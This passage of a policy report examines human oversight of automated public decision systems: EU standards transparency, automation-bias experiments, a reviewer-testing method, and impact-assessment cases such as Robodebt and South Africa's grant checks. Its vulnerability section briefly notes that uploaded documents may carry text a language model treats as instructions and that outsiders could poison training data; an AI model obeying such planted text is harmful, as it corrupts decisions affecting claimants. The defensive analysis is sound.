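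The complaint relies on two Court of Justice rulings. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the public should also know who writes them. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

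The Commission replied that standards have no legal effect until it cites them, and that the Court's reasoning therefore does not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The point about legal effect is sound, but people who learn what a standard requires only after citation can no longer influence it. The public enquiry partly answers this objection, though by then the committee has settled most of the text.

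Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate the work of JTC 21. The Commission replied that, according to a survey of the committee, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of it. The ETUC reports in its newsletter that only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and warns that they may not be representative. If 74 of them, a bare majority, belonged to those groups and everyone who did not answer came from industry, the groups would make up 38% of the whole committee. Independent experts may also have clients in the industry.

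Outsiders cannot check either side's account. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on the members' affiliations. The Commission has good reason to involve companies, since they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. It also argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude any company that provides AI systems, but publishing each expert's employer would not exclude anyone.

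Numbers are also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years of meetings. In seminar slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC complains that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each of the 34 countries. It has a right to give a formal opinion, which the slides describe as having "limited teeth". The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, so only part can go to AI.

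Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and the Commission notes that more disclosure could affect this business model. A price of about €100 is trivial for a software company but a real obstacle for a claimant who wants to know what the "override" button should do, especially if one standard refers to several others. Once a standard has been cited, the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling gives the public a strong claim to access it. A public body can also fund such work and publish it free of charge, as NIST does.

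The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether a private committee should make these decisions. The rules may change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

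The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. This limit is hard to apply to human oversight. For example, a rule that reviewers must have at least 30 minutes per file would protect claimants, but it would also regulate the reviewers' working conditions.

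The risk management draft avoids such decisions differently. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This weakens the charge that a committee of engineers decides how much harm to people's rights is tolerable, but it leaves the decision to the provider, which has an interest in the answer. The benefits office could decide that flagging up to 10% of correct claims is acceptable. Its actual rate of 7.4% would then meet its own criterion, although it holds up 700 people with correct claims every month. If the Commission cited the standard, an inspector who thought 700 too many might first have to show that the criterion was unlawful.

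The draft's defenders can argue that no committee could choose one acceptable error rate for benefits models, exam software and border checks. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, and claimants can still challenge a refusal in court despite the presumption. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after its citation. But most of these safeguards operate only after a provider has chosen its criterion. A legislature could set an error limit for its own benefits system in advance and let the standard specify how to measure whether the benefits office stays within it.

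## Whether human reviewers catch errors, and how to test them

The benefits office's model flags 700 correct claims a month, and how many of those claimants lose time or money depends on how many of these flags the reviewers clear. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, an override button and a trained reviewer are not enough, and someone has to test whether they improve outcomes.

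The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. A benefits reviewer with automation bias holds a payment because the model flagged it, although a payslip in the file shows that the claim is correct. A reviewer with algorithm aversion pays a flagged claim that contains an error because the previous day's flags were wrong. The AI Act's duty of awareness mentions only automation bias.

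### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To create a pool of applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a lending game. Each player received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

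The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out those two inputs.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told everyone who had a model's advice whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

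The professionals barely followed either model. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

The advice still shifted their choices. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. With the generic model, choices shifted towards men and against Italians. The size of the shift towards men is less clear, because the team's conference paper reports that professionals discriminated against women, while the detailed analysis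 in the full report shows that reversal only among male professionals.

In their conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. Bankers with the generic model got back an average of 110 units per loan, but would have got back 120 by following its advice. That advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test set.

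Low effort, rather than aversion, could also explain the data. Professionals who decided alone did no better than chance. People paid about €5 to assess 12 pairs of strangers might click through without much thought and agree with any adviser about 55% of the time, whatever they think of algorithms.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch errors in a file. The professionals saw only facts that the generic model had also used, and they had no documents to check and nobody to call. They were also predicting how someone would perform, which checking could not have settled. The result applies most directly to hiring and lending decisions made from a short profile, where it gives good reason to doubt that a human will filter out a model's discrimination.

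Professionals who said they had relied on the model followed it no more than the others did, so their self-reports were not a useful measure of reliance. They also gave the generic model and the fair model the same fairness ratings. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

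### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments are closer to the work of a benefits office in one respect, because each case has an answer that a careful person could find. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

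Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the good advice the second group missed rather than the bad advice it received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct advice helped them greatly, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided. Bad advice therefore does cause harm, though the Pakistani trial cannot show how much.

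Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

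People are likely to trust a model after it gives ten correct answers in a row. The benefits office's model is wrong in seven flags out of ten. Its reviewers would have little reason to trust it so much if they learned how their cases turned out, but many reviewers never find out.

Warnings can help if they appear on the right cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show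 which one helped. The traffic light can also be wrong, and a reviewer who learns to relax whenever it is green is over-relying on it too.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Experiments use invented cases and small stakes. Evidence from real offices is much scarcer, and the best of it comes from a software fault.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that condensed hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

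For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros instead of real values, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared both versions with what the workers did.

The workers took the model seriously but did not always follow it. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label according to the recalculated score, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the model was introduced to 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of the cases that showed the label on screen, overriding it in about a third. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time.

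The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they investigated. The workers had apparently noticed something that the displayed score didn't reflect.

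This is good evidence that people can correct a model in a real office, but workers still investigated more than half of the families given a mandatory label by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the recalculated score is a better prediction but does not establish whether a child was in danger. The researchers also did not control who saw which score.

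Overriding a model does not always improve a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial gap in how workers treated the highest-risk cases. They also cite research on Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

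### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the reviewers had different information available to them. Allegheny's workers knew what the caller had said and could open the administrative records, which still held the correct information while the model was receiving zeros. The Commission's professionals had nothing to compare with the model's advice. The Pakistani physicians had other diagnostic resources, but only 12.5 minutes per case, on average, to use them.

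Allegheny's workers had also learned to screen calls before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well. They also suspect that it helped to show workers the score without reasons, because a list of reasons might have persuaded them not to look at the original data. This is a guess, since the list might equally have exposed the zeros.

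The kind of judgement matters too. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks such as flying or diagnosis, where the person could in principle establish the facts. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where every adviser is sometimes wrong and people see the mistakes. A reviewer could in principle establish whether a benefits claim contains an error, so this pattern suggests that over-reliance would be the office's main danger. Studies have also linked over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks, and have found less of it among people who must account for their decisions to others.

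No study has varied all these conditions together, so nobody can calculate from the existing studies how a particular office's reviewers will perform, but the studies do suggest where to look first. A reviewer who sees the claimant's documents, has time to read them and remembers how to decide a claim without a flag is much like the Allegheny workers. A reviewer who sees a summary produced by the same system is closer to the Commission's professionals.

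### Skill and caution in reviewing flags

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people pick out a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the benefits office, the signal is a wrong flag. A reviewer who clears a wrong flag scores a hit, and one who clears a correct flag, and so pays a faulty claim, raises a false alarm.

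Suppose the reviewers clear 40% of the 700 wrong flags and 10% of the 300 right ones. That leaves 420 wrong flags and 270 right ones in place. Their ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about −0.25 for 40% and about −1.28 for 10%, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. If the reviewers cleared 90% of the wrong flags and still cleared 10% of the right ones, d′ would be 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6, and 70 wrong flags would remain.

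Under the formula's assumptions, the reviewer forms an impression from each file of how likely the flag is to be wrong. This impression is stronger on average for wrong flags than for right ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The distance between the two averages is d′. The reviewer clears a flag when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the criterion. A reviewer with a strict criterion rarely contradicts the model, however good they are at telling right flags from wrong ones.

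| Reviewers | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 31% of files at random | 217 | 93 | 483 | 207 | 0 |
| Some skill, reluctant to overrule | 280 | 30 | 420 | 270 | 1.0 |
| Same skill, readier to overrule | 490 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 1.0 |
| High skill | 630 | 30 | 70 | 270 | 2.6 |

The first two groups both clear 310 flags a month, so an inspector who knew only the override rate could not tell reviewers who study the files from reviewers who toss a weighted coin.

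The two middle groups have nearly the same skill but different criteria. Moving from the stricter criterion to the looser one spares 210 people a wrongful hold and lets 60 more faulty claims through. Which criterion is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and d′ does not measure that harm.

The remedy also depends on whether the office needs to change reviewers' criterion or raise their d′. Reminding reviewers about automation bias, or telling them to pay when in doubt, mainly changes the criterion. To raise d′, the office has to give them what they need to tell right flags from wrong ones, such as an employer's payroll record or enough time to read the file.

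On this measure, Allegheny's workers were only modestly good at telling false mandatory labels from true ones. They overrode 43% of the false labels and at most 34% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.24 but perhaps not much more. But many of the false labels were probably hard to spot, because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones.

The calculation assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. It also counts all mistakes equally, so a wrongful hold that leads to an eviction counts the same as one that delays a payment by a day. An office should therefore report the numbers of wrongful holds and missed errors alongside d′.

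### More flags and less time

If the office flagged 5,000 claims a month instead of 1,000, its four reviewers would have about 7 minutes per claim instead of 36. The extra flags would also be less likely to be correct. Only 500 of the month's claims contain an error, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 flags would be wrong even if the model found every faulty claim.

If the reviewers still cleared 40% of the wrong flags, at least 2,700 would remain, compared with 420 before. To keep the number at 420, they would have to clear about 91% of the wrong flags. Doing that without clearing more than 10% of the right ones would take a d′ of about 2.6. They would also have only a fifth of the time, so they would be more likely to get worse than to reach that level.

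An office that lowers its threshold to catch more errors can therefore undo the safeguard of human review without changing its review rules. It could send reviewers only the cases where the model is least confident, but this requires reliable confidence scores.

### Checklists and live tests

The benefits office could tick every item on a compliance checklist and still leave 420 wrong flags uncorrected. A more detailed checklist could include the skills reviewers need or the longest time they may work without a break, but Langer and colleagues see no natural point at which to stop adding items.

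A live test measures the result directly. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, and Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that audits of anti-fraud systems should examine how examiners use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate. The benefits office could run such a test with seeded errors, meaning cases whose right answer the testers know and the reviewers do not:

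1. Someone outside the review team selects past claims that a thorough check has shown to be correct, and changes the names and other identifying details.
2. The tester attaches a flag and a plausible score to each claim and slips a few into the ordinary queue every day. Some claims with known errors go in as well, to measure false alarms.
3. The reviewers handle the seeded claims like any others.
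4. The tester intercepts each result before it triggers a letter or a payment, and counts how many wrong flags the reviewers cleared.

The number of seeded claims depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the office needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected detection rate. With p = 0.4 and m = 0.1, n is 92.2, so 93 correct claims with false flags will estimate a 40% detection rate to within 10 percentage points. At 36 minutes each, they take about 56 hours, or 9% of the reviewers' month, and the office could spread them over a quarter. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many claims, about 369.

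This sample can measure the team's performance but is too small to measure each reviewer's. With four reviewers, each has only about 23 of the 93 claims, so the margin of error for any one person is 20 points either way. The formula also treats the cases as independent. If one reviewer clears nearly everything and another almost nothing, the result depends heavily on who got which file, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

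The office can use the same method to compare review procedures. For half of the seeded claims, for example, it could show the flag only after the reviewer had recorded an opinion of the file. Langer and colleagues suggest controlled experiments of this kind to find which explanations help reviewers most. The office could also share the results with the reviewers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

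A seeded test contains only mistakes that the tester thought of. If the model wrongly flags people who file late at night, and all the seeded claims were filed at noon, the test will not show whether reviewers notice the pattern. Seeded files may also look too tidy, and reviewers who suspect a test will be more careful than usual, so the result will show what they can catch rather than what they usually catch.

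The test also does not cover the 200 faulty claims that the model never flags. It is poorly suited to unfairness, which may appear only across hundreds of decisions that are each defensible on their own. A tester also cannot seed an unfair decision without an agreed definition of fairness.

Rechecking a random sample of real decisions fills some of these gaps, because the sample can include mistakes that nobody anticipated. But the second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, and will probably defer to the earlier decision if they can see it. An office that has the resources for both methods should use both, and hide the first decision from the second reviewer.

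### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that prescribe human oversight, including some on the Allegheny model. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that the evidence they do mention is usually about the limits of oversight.

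Green argues that most research shows that people cannot do what these policies require. Yet the policies allow a government to use an algorithm because a person checks it. This makes flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output. An office that assures parliament that a human reviews every flag makes its system look acceptable, even if the reviewers uphold 420 wrong flags a month.

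*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to outperform people, and then appoint those same people to catch its mistakes.

Green proposes two-stage "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone or banning them altogether. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency would have to publish the justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

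People do sometimes catch errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites examples, and Allegheny County provides another. These cases weaken Green's general claim, but they hardly affect the proposal that each agency provide evidence about its own system. Allegheny's results came from experienced workers with access to the original data, so another office cannot assume it will get the same results by hiring a reviewer.

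Human reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than catching errors. *Better together* identifies two in the literature. Humans can be held accountable where machines cannot, and they can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. A benefits reviewer who misses most wrong flags might still listen to a claimant who was in hospital when the deadline passed. That is a good reason to give claimants a person to talk to, but it does little to show that the model is safe. If the reviewer lacks the time or power to change the outcome, naming them as accountable makes them the scapegoat that Green warns about.

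Part of the disagreement is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, apply it to reviewers who correct individual outputs, developers who watch for patterns and retrain the model, and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. Gaube and colleagues accept that people can easily miss errors and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. An office that followed their framework would do much of what Green wants, but it would not need public approval before it started.

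The hardest objection to answer is that banning every system whose reviewers perform badly could leave claimants worse off. If the office could not use its model and its staff checked 1,000 random claims instead, they would find about 50 errors rather than up to 300, and would question 950 people with correct claims rather than 700. Green's requirement for evidence that the algorithm improves decisions allows for this comparison, but the public has to see both sets of figures. Public approval also does not guarantee fairness, because most voters do not claim benefits and may be content with a system that is harsh to those who do.

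Still, the written justification would be useful even without a vote, because the office would have to state how many wrong flags its reviewers leave in place, not just that a human checks every flag. A legislature that would accept 70 wrong flags a month might well refuse 420.

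## Vulnerabilities and how impact assessments look for them

A legislature that wants to limit wrong flags also needs to know what causes them. The cause is often a vulnerability, a weakness in a decision system's model, data, interface, organisation or security that can lead to wrong or unlawful decisions.

If the benefits office's model is more likely to flag claims as fraudulent because they were filed late at night, it has a vulnerability, even in a month when nobody files late. If the model then flags a nurse's correct claim, the flag is an error. The harm is the error's effect on the nurse, who may miss a rent payment, and the risk combines how likely that harm is with how serious it would be. An attack occurs if a fraudster works out that the model is less likely to flag claims filed at noon and files a false claim then.

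Errors can also occur without a vulnerability. Every risk model flags some correct claims, and the office accepted this when it chose its threshold. An error is a sign of a vulnerability when it belongs to a pattern that the office could remove, or when the decision would have no legal basis even if the model were accurate.

### Where the weakness can be

| Location | Example in the benefits office | Who might notice first |
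|---|---|---|
| Rule or target | The model predicts which claims staff used to reject, including those they rejected wrongly | A lawyer or an experienced caseworker |
| Data | The payroll records are a year old | A claimant who has changed jobs |
| Model | Filing late at night raises the score | Someone who tests the model |
| Interface with staff | The screen shows "error detected" instead of a probability | A reviewer |
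| Organisation and appeals | Claimants cannot submit a new payslip on appeal | An advice worker |
| Security | A stranger can change a claimant's bank details | A security specialist |

Fixing one vulnerability rarely fixes another. A better model won't correct a claimant's outdated payroll record, and updating the record won't help if the rule is unlawful.

Security weaknesses need separate attention because people deliberately look for them. Applicants may word a claim so that the model scores it as harmless. An uploaded document may contain text that a language model treats as an instruction. An insider could change the threshold, or an outsider could get false cases into the training data. An impact assessment can establish who could do these things and whether anyone would notice, but testing whether an attack works requires a specialist and a test copy of the system.

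### An unlawful rule in Australia

The main weakness of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was the rule it applied. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the recipient did not supply payslips, the government spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as proof of a debt.

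A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record would show A$13,000 for the year. The software would average this over 26 fortnights and flag A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

The conclusion is wrong despite the correct arithmetic, because Australian law required these benefits to be calculated separately for each fortnight. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion.

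Checking one example on paper against the statute would have been enough to find the problem. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead anyway.

### Risk selection without safeguards in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's inputs had included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Lawfully resident foreigners can also receive the benefit, so being foreign was no sign of a false claim. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the staff who checked the selected applications could not see why the model had picked them.

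Most of the damage came later. If parents could not document a small part of their own contribution to the costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. It treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. The highest administrative court upheld the strict recoveries for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A flawless model would not have prevented the scandal, because many of the families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies rather than through the model.

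An assessor with a list of the model's inputs could have spotted nationality in minutes and asked the authority to justify it. Whether foreigners were flagged disproportionately is harder to determine because it requires data on outcomes and an agreed measure of unequal treatment. To find the missing safeguards, the assessor would have had to follow one selected family's case to the final demand for repayment, since an assessment of the model alone would have stopped when a human took over the file.

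### Out-of-date records in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. The social security agency, SASSA, vets applicants automatically by looking them up in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and checking with banks how much money they received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is ineligible. The checks match records and apply a fixed limit, so they resemble Finland's rule-based software more than a risk model.

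The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025 the judge held that both checks were unreasonable and unfair (Twala, 2025). People remained in the databases long after they had stopped earning or studying, and both sides accepted that the records were unreliable. The government had argued that applicants should keep the records up to date. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including money the applicant was holding for someone else.

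Applicants could appeal, but the rules did not let them submit new evidence. If SASSA had rejected someone because of an old employment record, that person could not submit a letter showing that the job had ended. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

It is less clear how many people the checks wrongly excluded, because nobody had counted wrong decisions. The applicants cited a 2021 report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate was inferred from how often people change jobs and from the unemployment data being one to two years old.

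Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic fall in grant recipients to the digital process. But in April 2022, when approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Some people lost the grant because of the lower limit rather than a faulty record.

The case is still open. Twala granted leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for SASSA told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with humans would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and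 have the information corrected.

That defence depends on an appeal that works. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the applicants told the court the databases were wrong in 33% of cases and 99% of appeals failed. If a third of the records were wrong, the high failure rate is unlikely to mean that the first decisions were nearly always right. The paralysis argument is a strong objection to reviewing 15 million files by hand, but a much weaker one to having staff look at the cases in which an applicant disputes a record. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was still waiting for the judgment on 25 November 2026.

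A trial run would have exposed the weakness in the data. SASSA could have run the checks on 400 people whom caseworkers had confirmed as eligible from documents. If the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, a random sample of that size would have measured the rate to within about 5 percentage points. The first few dozen wrong rejections would also have shown which database was causing the errors.

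According to Twala, SASSA's own reports described the bank check as a blunt instrument. Twala concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. As in Australia, people inside the government knew about the weakness, but the system continued to run.

### How an impact assessment works

An impact assessment is a structured review, done before a system is used, of whom the system could harm and which safeguards it needs. The assessment team describes the decision and the system's part in it, and lists the groups of people affected. For each group, the team considers what could go wrong, how bad the harm would be and whether it could be undone. The team then chooses safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. It repeats the assessment when the system changes.

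*Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act* (2021), by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that whether such an assessment holds anyone to account depends on who carries it out and whom they answer to. According to the paper, it also depends on what triggers the assessment, what is exempt, when it takes place, and how far the public can take part and see the result. Canada has set rules on most of these points for its federal departments.

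### The benefits office fills in Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments determine a system's impact level with an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The government added more detailed questions in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

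The risk questions cover six areas. The last column contains invented scores for the benefits office:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The project questions include why the department wants to automate and whether it needs new legal authority. The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, health and finances, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions carry the most points and cover personal information and measures to keep the data accurate and reduce bias.

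The office's raw score is 93 out of 169, or 55%, which would put its system at level III. Scores up to 25% are level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

The mitigation questions come next and are worth up to 77 points. Ten are for consulting people and 67 are for safeguards such as audit trails, data checks, privacy protection and a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its raw score, and one that earns less gets no deduction.

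Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the office needs 62 points to reduce its score from 93 to 93 × 0.85, or about 79. That is 47% of the maximum, which puts the system at level II instead of level III.

That single point matters to claimants because level III requires a human to make the final decision and level II does not. The level is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs, but here the office could use an audit trail and a privacy plan to avoid the requirement for a human decision. There is a case for rewarding safeguards, since they make a system less dangerous, but the model would flag the same 700 correct claims with or without these two.

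The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review every system at impact level II or above. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, and test and monitor the outcomes. It must also complete the impact assessment questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and publish the final results on a government website.

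Another weakness in the scoring is that the instructions tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also means that a department can get a lower risk score by not knowing the answers to risk questions. If the office did not know the answers to risk questions that should have added ten points, its raw score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would be at level II without any deduction.

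This is a realistic problem for offices that buy their models. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into guiding questions for a recruitment system built on another company's language model (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). They found that the builder may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. Under the Canadian instructions, a supplier that withholds information could make a system look safer. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) partly guards against this by requiring departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, but testing a model does not reveal what its supplier trained it on.

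### Who sees the assessment and who can stop the project

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to users of certain credit scoring and insurance systems. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need that authority's approval. For a benefits office, the duty will begin with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

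The Act provides for a template, which can easily become a box-filling exercise. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to publish fuller guidance with the template. ENNHRI also considers it essential to involve outsiders, including bodies that know the people affected. The members of an office's project team have probably never claimed the benefit themselves.

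ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives any organisation guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible and what to record. The standard is voluntary, and the organisation decides who may read the result.

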